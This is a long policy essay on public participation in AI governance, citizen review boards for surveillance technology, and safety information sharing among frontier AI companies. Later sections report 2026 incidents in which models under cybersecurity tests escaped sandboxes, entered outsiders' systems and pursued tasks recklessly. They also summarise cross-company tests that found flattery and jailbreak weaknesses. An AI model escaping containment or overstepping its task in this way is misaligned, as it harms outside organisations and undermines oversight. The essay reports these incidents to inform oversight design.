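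Those who do take part depend on what the organisers tell them. In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the examples. By the end they also viewed AI more favourably, as Meta's participants did. This does not prove that the organisers steered anyone. Swiss people already trusted universities far more than technology companies, and learning about a subject can reasonably make it less frightening. But in both cases the organisers had an interest in AI, and there is no way to know whether a briefing by trade unionists or safety campaigners would have had the same effect.

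Organisers can test for this. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes a 2023 Deliberative Poll on the state's future that had two control groups. One watched the briefing video but did not join the discussions, and the other did neither. Comparing the two shows how much the video alone changed people's minds. A stricter test would be to give groups briefings by different authors and check whether they reached the same conclusions.

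The choice of question can matter as much as the briefing. Meta asked how chatbots should behave, not whether it should release them. Under a proposed California bill, legislative leaders and a senior state official would choose the topics for Engaged California, and outside funders would have no say, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. That would keep an AI company from paying for a consultation on a question it liked, though politicians could still avoid questions they did not want answered.

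### When AI summarises what people said

Forty people can read and edit their own report, as the Swiss members did on a large screen, but thousands cannot, so organisers increasingly use AI to sort and summarise comments. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, supports this use but warns that the software tends to lose uncommon views and exaggerate agreement. In one of Weinberg's imagined cases, 200 of 10,000 people who comment on a transport plan worry about its effect on an immigrant neighbourhood. A small assembly might have missed this 2% by chance. The larger consultation reaches them, but their particular worry disappears when the software files their comments under "community impact".

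When comments are in several languages, a summary may also reflect the majority-language speakers' view of the issue. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody has time to read the originals. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software classified their comments and letting them object. Weinberg also suggests testing independently whether the software preserves rare views as well as human readers do. When the California Office of Data and Innovation used AI to analyse comments from state employees, it recorded the prompts and model versions so that others could audit the work. It gave up trying to rank the results because the data did not support a ranking.

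AI can also help people find common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement meant to win wide support, and revises it in response to the group's criticism. In experiments in Britain published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The researchers found that the revised statements gave weight to dissenting views. Participants could object to the drafts, while people who comment on a government website usually see only the final report.

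### Months of deliberation, weeks between models

Deliberation is slow compared with AI development. Engaged California took more than five months from its launch to its report. The French convention took about nine months, and another 14 passed before parliament's climate law took effect. Leading AI companies often release new models within weeks of each other. If a new model appears every six weeks, nearly four would be released during a consultation as long as California's.

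Meta's forums illustrate how quickly questions about AI can become outdated. In October 2023, participants discussed chatbots. A year later, Meta held a new forum for 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Community Forums*. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) explains that the questions were now about AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, because the technology had advanced.

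OpenAI's survey suggests how a company could consult the public faster. In one version of its method, AI found where people disagreed with the Model Spec, proposed new wording and tested it. A company could repeat that process for every release. But the automated method missed concerns that a researcher noticed, such as participants' concern for a user who only hints at suicide. It also gave people no time to learn or change their minds.

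Organisers can avoid some of the problem by asking about values instead of products. The principle that AI should respect people with disabilities applies as well to the models of 2026 as it did to Claude 3, whereas a view on whether a chatbot should remember last week's conversation may be out of date within a year.

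## What standing citizen review boards can compel

A citizen review board stays in place, so it can respond if an agency or company later breaks its word, whereas a citizens' assembly usually disbands once it has made its proposals. Several cities have set up review boards to examine police surveillance technology. Their record is some of the best evidence on how a similar board might fare with an AI company. The members are mostly volunteers whom politicians appoint for their expertise or local ties, rather than people chosen by lot.

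### Oakland makes its police ask first

Oakland, California, created its nine-member Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents objected to a plan to feed more than 700 cameras and other sensors into one surveillance centre. At the commission's second meeting, a deputy police chief publicly explained for the first time how the police used devices that imitate phone masts to locate people's phones. The police had been using them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring a warrant to use the devices, and the city council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, which the council later ended, according to The Oaklandside (2021).

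The commission spent 18 months developing a law on surveillance technology, which the council passed in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure. Before a city department acquires a new technology, it must give the commission a report on the likely effects and a policy for its use. The commission then has 90 days to advise the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. The council can overrule the commission, but it must first consider the advice and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no alternative would work as well with less harm. It must reconsider that decision every year, after the department reports on how it used the technology.

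Under the law, if the commission misses its deadline on a new technology, the department can go to the council without the commission's advice. If the commission misses its deadline on a technology already in use, the city must stop using it unless the council approves it within four meetings. Anyone can sue the city for breaking this law, and secrecy agreements that conflict with it are void.

A dispute over number-plate readers, cameras that record passing cars, tested these powers. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending use of the cameras for two years because the police had not produced the required annual audits. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the records. The police produced some in August and admitted they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. The records showed that the FBI had more access to the data than the department's policy allowed.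 The police also acknowledged keeping scans for two years, although their limit was six months. The commission's chair, Brian Hofer, who had been asking for records since 2019, sued the city as a private citizen.

The commission had no lawyer or investigator of its own, and the one city official who supported it had other duties. Hofer concluded that such a commission could not work without an inspector general, a full-time official who can examine an agency's records directly.

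In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which runs number-plate cameras across the United States, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The council approved the contract 7–1 in December, as KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reports. The council added a ban on access by federal and out-of-state agencies, according to Kurrant's *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras*. The commission had worried about data sharing, so its advice may have influenced the terms even though it did not stop the purchase. The city had still not signed the contract in August 2026, and nobody had explained why, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026).

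The commission has since become more favourable to the cameras. In June 2026 five members unanimously advised the council that the benefits of number-plate readers outweighed the costs, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The vote concerned the past year's use rather than a new contract, so it does not directly contradict its October vote. But at its next meeting the commission was due to hear allegations that two regional intelligence networks had broken state law by accessing Flock data. The agenda named six commissioners for the nine seats, and the commission needs five to meet.

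### San Diego's board loses, then the council changes its mind

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by the local campaign group PANA. The backlash led to a 2022 law under which the council and a Privacy Advisory Board review the city's surveillance technologies every year.

San Diego's law nearly failed because it required too many reviews. It gave departments one year to get their existing technologies approved, but more than 300 needed review, according to StateScoop. The first review took eight months, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune (2024). At that rate, reviewing 300 technologies one at a time would take 200 years. The council extended the deadline to September 2026 and narrowed the law. In July 2026, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board still had 24 technologies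 to review, according to its *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). Oakland's law handles a backlog better because the commission reviews existing technologies in order of their potential effect on civil liberties, starting with the most serious.

In November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board unanimously advised the council to stop using number-plate readers until the police had made a list of changes, according to its minutes (2026). A week later a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the advice, 10News reports. The full council then approved the readers 5–3, according to Figueroa (2025) in *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*.

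On 16 November 2026, San Diego's city council voted 7–0 to end the use of Flock, five months after a majority had voted to continue the contract, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw its approval of the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The mayor had the power to veto the Flock decision, as Bowen (2026) notes in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*.

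Public opposition probably mattered more than the board's year-old advice. Most speakers before the 2025 vote opposed the readers, many because they feared that federal immigration officers would get the data, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). But the law gave opponents another chance by requiring the council to renew its approval every year.

Volunteers may not stay long enough to see such a reversal. In January 2026 two members of Berkeley's police oversight board resigned, complaining that the city kept overturning the board's findings and that they had trouble getting records. Their departure left four of the board's nine seats filled, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Police oversight board members resign* (2026).

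### A British committee that reviews algorithms

In 2019, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, and the area's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee to advise on the force's data projects. Its members include lawyers, academics and people with community work experience. The committee publishes its advice, but the chief constable decides whether to follow it.

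The committee's best-known refusal came in 2020. The Home Office had paid for software, developed by a team based at the force, to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had claimed it was up to 75% accurate, but then found a coding error, and correcting it reduced the accuracy to below 20%. The committee unanimously rejected a proposal to continue developing the system in its existing form, and the police never used it in operations. This was an easy case for the committee because the developers had found the fault themselves. It is harder to know whether the force would have given up a tool that worked well but treated people unfairly.

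Reviewing projects one at a time also misses everyday use of AI. In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, retired after severe criticism of the evidence his force had used to support banning Israeli football fans from a match in Birmingham. The evidence included an earlier match that never took place, an error produced by Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An ethics committee cannot review every question an officer asks a chatbot. The committee will also need a new sponsor, because the government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

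### New York's task force without documents

New York City's task force had a broader job but weaker powers. In December 2017, the city council passed a law creating the task force to recommend how the city should oversee the automated systems its agencies used to make decisions, such as where to send police officers or which school a child attends. The mayor appointed city officials, academics and campaigners to it in May 2018.

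The law did not give the task force a right to documents, and it expressly allowed agencies to withhold proprietary information and anything that might interfere with law enforcement. In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, told the city council that the city had not identified any of its automated systems for the task force to study. The task force therefore had to make recommendations about systems it could not examine. Its report, published that November, gave only general recommendations and did not list the systems in use.

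The mayor responded by creating a post to oversee algorithms, but the next mayor's administration abolished it in early 2022. A law passed that year requires agencies to report each year which algorithmic tools they use. As a result, the city began to publish the basic information the task force had needed, more than two years after the task force disbanded.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The nearest example of outside review at a large technology company is Meta's Oversight Board, which has ruled on what may appear on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. Its members are experts such as lawyers, journalists and former politicians, not ordinary citizens. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, which started with $130 million, so the board can employ its own staff and Meta cannot cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling.

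The Oversight Board's decision on whether a particular post stays up is binding on Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Its recommendations on Meta's wider policies are advisory, but Meta has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. In a 2023 case about Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, Meta followed the board's order to remove a video in which he threatened opponents with violence, but refused its recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

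In 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals from users and issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. Because it decides so few cases, its recommendations matter more than its rulings, as they can affect everyone who uses the platforms. By the end of 2025 it had made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had carried out or made progress on about three quarters. That share includes partial measures, and a minor clarification of the rules counts as much as a major policy change.

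Meta has also kept information from the board. When the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Meta 46 questions. Meta declined to answer seven of them, and the board could not compel it to. The board later said publicly that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

Meta also does not have to consult the board before it acts. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. In April, when the changes were already in force, the board criticised them as hasty. In January 2026 the board took its first case on Meta's power to disable an account permanently, but it still has no authority over whether Meta releases an AI model.

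### The powers that made a difference

| Board | Right to documents | Review before use | Own staff | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Reports required by law, though police withheld other records | Yes | No, as of 2021 | Council must consider its advice |
| San Diego | Yearly reports required by law | Yes | Relies on city staff | Council must vote again every year |
| West Midlands | Sees what the force presents | Usually | Small secretariat | None in law |
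| New York | None it could enforce | No | Relied on city staff | None |
| Oversight Board | Meta can decline to answer | No | Yes | Meta must reply within 60 days |

A review board first needs the power to compel documents. New York's task force could not judge systems it was refused access to. In Oakland, partial records were enough to show that the police had broken their own rules, but the commission got those records only after two years and an order from a council committee.

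Early review also seems to help. The West Midlands committee rejected software that was still in development, whereas Oakland's commission opposed a Flock network that already had nearly 300 cameras in the city. By then the police used the cameras every day and could point to crimes the cameras had helped solve. San Diego's reversal shows that a city can withdraw an established technology, but doing so took another year of argument and a scheduled vote.

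The Oversight Board's staff and secure funding let it produce detailed rulings and track Meta's promises. Oakland's volunteers had to investigate the police in their spare time, while Seattle's privacy office had 18 people in 2021, three of whom worked full-time on the city's surveillance law.

A duty to answer prevents an institution from ignoring advice unnoticed, though it cannot make the institution agree. The duty is stronger if the institution must reach a new decision, as San Diego's council must every year, than if it only has to send a reply.

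These few cases come mostly from left-leaning Californian cities whose councils were already worried about surveillance. A board with the same powers might achieve less where politicians are keener on the technology.

Citizens can hold more than advisory power. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* reports that residents of Porto Alegre, Brazil, decided how to spend more than 10% of the city's budget. Over 14,000 people took part each year, and they also monitored how the city spent the previous year's money. Later city governments weakened the process, which depended more on the mayor's support than on law.

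### The power to contest a decision

Cohen and Suzor (2024) explain in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that public consultation alone often disappoints because the AI company usually chooses the subject and the participants, then decides which recommendations are practical. The company can leave out the questions that most threaten its business. They still see value in consultation, but argue that people outside the company also need ways to challenge its decisions without waiting to be consulted.

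They set out three conditions for this. People must be able to organise, because few individuals have the time or money to fight a company alone. Power must be divided among several bodies that can check one another, so that a campaign blocked by one can turn to another. People also need information that the company does not control. In San Diego, campaigners could press their case at an annual vote, and in Oakland, Hofer could go to court when the police failed to produce all the records.

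One example is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. Complaints, press reports, lawsuits, an ombudsman and parliamentary inquiries helped expose it. None of these had to be able to stop the scheme alone.

Cohen and Suzor point out that a court can intervene in a company's decision only if the law restricts what the company may do. Someone who thinks a new AI model is too dangerous to release may have no case if no law limits how dangerous a model can be. Lawsuits also tend to require an injury, so they are little help in preventing a catastrophe.

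Even a board with strong formal powers can fail. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's head, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after staff threatened to leave and investors objected. Cohen and Suzor note that the board never gave clear and persuasive reasons, so outsiders saw the dismissal as arbitrary. A board that confronts an AI company needs evidence it can show to others and allies who will act on that evidence.

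A review board also needs protection from the company it oversees. Google dissolved an AI ethics board in 2019 after employees objected to some of its members, and Twitter disbanded its safety council after Elon Musk bought the company. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 over a plan to develop Taser-equipped drones for schools. Cohen and Suzor suggest that a law could establish such positions or an independent committee could make the appointments.

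### What a board over a frontier company would need

A board overseeing a frontier AI company would need the company's internal test results, incident reports and risk assessments, including those for models that only its staff use. The board would also need the power to ask a court or regulator to enforce its requests, or it could end up like New York's task force.

The board would also need to see a model before release, while the company can still change it easily. Oakland's 90-day deadline would be too long to apply to every model, because if a company released one every six weeks, the board would usually have at least two reviews under way at once. The board could instead rank its work, as Oakland does, and review only models that were much more capable than their predecessors. The review period should start when the company has handed over all the documents, so that it gains nothing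 by withholding them. If the board then missed the deadline, the company could release the model but would have to announce that the review was unfinished.

Lay members would need technical staff, or money to hire auditors, to interpret the test results. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of a level 2 audit at $1 million, so ten audits a year would cost at least $10 million. Meta's initial payment to the Oversight Board's trust would cover that for 13 years. The company would also have to answer the board in writing before releasing the model, since a reply 60 days later would be of little use.

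### Secrecy and security clearance

Oakland could cancel secrecy agreements because the public has a strong claim to know how its own police watch it. An AI company has better reasons for keeping some of its secrets. Board members could sign confidentiality agreements covering trade secrets, but someone other than the company would have to decide what counts as a trade secret. Cohen and Suzor argue that companies' claims to trade secrecy should be open to challenge, as governments' claims to secrecy often are.

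If a board wanted to see the government's classified tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon, its members would need security clearance. In the United States, clearance usually takes months and is normally open only to citizens, although people all over the world use American models. The government would in effect decide who could serve, and a board chosen by lot would lose everyone who failed or refused the checks. Members who saw the evidence could not tell the public what had persuaded them.

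A board can still publish useful findings based on secret evidence. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government body whose five members have security clearance, investigated the National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A majority also concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. Congress ended the mass collection the following year.

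An AI board could divide the work in a similar way. A few members and staff with clearance would examine the secret evidence, then tell the lay members how serious the danger was and how sure they were. The lay members would decide whether the danger was acceptable. They would have to trust their colleagues' account of the facts, but those colleagues would work for the board, not the company.

A government can remove members of a board even after granting them security clearance. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member when it needs three for a quorum.

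## Do competing AI companies share what they know?

Engineers at rival AI companies need their employers' permission to show each other a dangerous test result, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to provide it. The Forum's *Progress Update* on the first year reports that members shared information covered by the agreement, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about subjects such as biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask.

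The Forum has not published the agreement itself or any count of what members exchanged. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings members share each year, whether one company supplies most of them, how long companies wait before sharing them, or whether the recipients fixed anything in response. The Forum's statement that the information supported its members' safety work could be true whether the pool is very useful or barely used. Publishing a yearly total, the number of contributing members and the typical delay would help show how useful it is without helping attackers.

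### Two rivals test each other's models

AI companies have made some of their exchanges public. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
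| Better results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models, or better | Claude was good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them |
| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were readier to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons | Some jailbreaks worked better on Claude than on o3 and o4-mini |
| Other findings | Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily | Claude declined up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy; OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more errors |

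A company can end up training its models to pass the tests it knows, so a rival's tests may reveal faults that its own tests miss. Both companies also published results that embarrassed them. But the models were already on the market, and neither company let the other examine its weights or training data. The exercise therefore showed that rivals will check each other's products, which is easier than telling each other about a danger only one of them has seen.

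Even this limited access depended on goodwill. Wired reported that same summer that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

### Figures that competitors could use

In November 2026 OpenAI published something closer to a trade secret. Before a company teaches a model to act as an assistant, it trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and a common measure of its success is log-perplexity:

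L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower figure means better prediction. A model would score about 0.9 if it gave every correct token a probability of 41%, and 0.69 if it gave each one 50%.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Working outside OpenAI, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) soon used the data to calculate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times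 as fast. The test text was a small sample from OpenAI's own code, so part of the change could be a measurement artefact.

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to go past a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

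Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Anthropic did so four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented the company's curve "in kind" but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, lists some of the evidence:

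| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The two companies' figures are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 1,170, but one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800. The first model scores 0.9 per token and the second 0.65, so the second appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone although it is no better. For now, rivals can compare only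 how fast their curves are falling.

The exchange suggests that a company will release sensitive figures if a competitor goes first. A month earlier, Anthropic had redacted details from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping its rivals. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had no inside information but suspected that the redacted details included perplexity figures. According to oaoage, Anthropic now plans to share data with OpenAI and others on several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring.

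### The test incidents of summer 2026

A company can know how fast a rival's models are improving without knowing which accident to guard against. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed the same kind of accident within about two months. AI models being tested for hacking ability had entered real computer systems belonging to outsiders.

| Disclosed in 2026 | By | Incident |
|---|---|---|
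| 21 July | OpenAI | Models escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three Claude models entered the systems of three organisations |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own test |
| August | Meta | A model entered another company's systems |
| September | Anthropic | A fourth incident came to light, from January |
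| September | Google | Gemini models entered the systems of three companies |

CNN reported Meta's incident, and The Indian Express reported Google's. In the British incident, unlike Anthropic's, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Companies did not disclose the incidents in the order they happened. Anthropic's earliest incident, in January, was the last it made public. The disclosures alone therefore cannot show that any company repeated a mistake after hearing about it from a rival, even though the sequence of dates could suggest it.

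Anthropic has given the most detailed account of how it responded. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The search covered 141,006 test runs. On 27 July, Anthropic told the two affected organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. It also urged other AI companies to check their own records.

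### Would an earlier warning have helped?

OpenAI's disclosure was an effective warning. Within three days, Anthropic found intrusions it had missed for months. If any company had noticed such an incident in January and told the others, they could have searched their records then, and Anthropic might have avoided the three incidents that followed.

But companies can share only what at least one of them has noticed. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, when it was assembling records for METR, because its first search had missed a set of tests. Anthropic says it then widened the search to about 481 million records. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside contractor, and all involved an internet connection that should not have existed. If Anthropic had caught the January incident at the time, it could have corrected the fault without hearing from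 anyone else. Better internal monitoring would therefore probably have prevented more than better sharing between companies.

The warning also had to be general. OpenAI's models had escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about, while Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake, so repairing OpenAI's flaw would not have helped Anthropic. Anthropic only needed to know that a supposedly sealed test might not be sealed.

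Anthropic says it began its search after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that Anthropic had received no earlier private warning through the Frontier Model Forum, or none that prompted a search. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could have warned it sooner. OpenAI may have needed the time before 21 July to work out what had happened.

When companies share information quickly, their early explanations can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, since Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. A company that relied only on the July account would have checked its network connections but might not have examined how its models reasoned. Companies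 can reduce this problem by sending the warning first and the diagnosis later, and by clearly labelling each.

Correctly identifying the cause of a problem does not provide a fix. When Anthropic recreated part of the most serious incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### What aviation learned from a hill in Virginia

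In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the following year. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others, and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

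People who unintentionally break a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, which gives pilots a selfish reason to describe their mistakes. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

The number of reports shows that many people will report their own errors if they trust the organization that collects the reports and gain something by reporting. It does not measure how much safer the system has made flying, and NASA does not verify most of what people tell it.

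AI companies could most easily copy the pilots' reporting system for their employees. An engineer who accidentally left a safeguard off could report it to a neutral body and gain protection from punishment. Protecting the company itself would be more controversial, because it may have profited from the shortcut that caused the problem. An AI company's report might also reveal trade secrets, which a pilot's report does not contain.

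### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

Something similar happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island knew about the incident, and they made much the same mistake when a valve stuck there.

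By the end of 1979 the nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The heads of the companies see how their plants compare with everyone else's, but the public does not. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade costs a company money.

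In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how this pressure worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The federal regulator closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's head then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Output rose from about 56% of the maximum in 1980 to about 90% in most years since 2000. INPO was not solely responsible for these improvements. The regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators had strong commercial reasons to keep their plants running.

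Most of INPO's members were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by making a distant plant safer. They also knew that another serious accident could close all of them. AI companies may face a similar shared risk, but they compete fiercely for customers. INPO was backed by a regulator that could shut a plant, whereas the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such regulator behind it.

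### Banks that warn each other about hackers

Cybersecurity offers a closer comparison, because its pools include direct competitors. After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries began to form information sharing and analysis centres. The one for finance has about 5,000 member firms. A bank that detects an attack can send the others the attacker's internet address or a sample of the malicious software. Sharing this reveals very little about the bank's own business, and the same attacker may target the other banks the same day.

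A government scheme for exchanging such data automatically has done less well. Nextgov reported in 2018 that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to it, while about 190 were receiving its warnings. Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the number of warnings shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after a major contributor stopped taking part. Companies had gained legal protection for contributing, but they received the warnings whether or not they contributed.

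| | Aviation reporting | INPO | Cybersecurity centres | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Individuals | Operators and inspectors | Firms | AI companies |
| Why they supply it | To avoid a penalty | Grades that peers and the insurer see | To receive warnings in return; some legal protection | To receive warnings in return |
| Host | NASA | Independent staff whom the industry pays | Usually staff whom members pay | Staff whom members pay |
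| Can the host check for silence? | No | Yes, by inspection | Rarely | No sign of it in public documents |

The Forum most resembles a cybersecurity centre. That model is probably enough for sharing jailbreaks because a jailbreak, much like a sample of malicious software, threatens everyone and discloses little about the company that found it. Companies are less likely to volunteer warnings about what their next models can do, so the Forum might need inspectors or an insurer to get them.

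### Is antitrust law really in the way?

American antitrust law bans some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, whatever the reason. Courts judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing information about a security flaw normally falls in the second group. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jointly said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

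OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as a precedent. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

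An agreement to slow down is legally riskier than an agreement to share warnings, because it limits what competitors offer their customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported a group of antitrust experts' views on such agreements. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted government guidance, such as the letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineering society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected that defence.

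Pachocki's common limits could therefore cause more difficulty than anything the Forum's members now share. Kaplan describes them as limits each company would adopt individually. That is probably legally safer than a joint contract, but a court could still find that the companies had an understanding. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the push for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". If OpenAI is right that safety work doesn't require an exemption, companies that want one should have to say what else they would use it for.

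### Lawsuits and an unreliable shield

A company's lawyers worry about liability as well as antitrust law. Suppose one company warns another of a flaw, and the other takes three months to fix it. If a criminal exploits the flaw during that time, the victim's lawyers can use the warning as evidence that the company knew. The company that sent the warning has also created a record that its own product had the flaw, so both companies may feel safer putting nothing in writing.

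Congress addressed this problem for ordinary hacking with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats as the law prescribes, exempts that sharing from antitrust law, and limits how regulators can use the information against them. But Congress let the act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it in November, and early in 2026 extended it only until 30 September that year. Such short extensions make it hard for companies to build a permanent system that relies on the act's protection.

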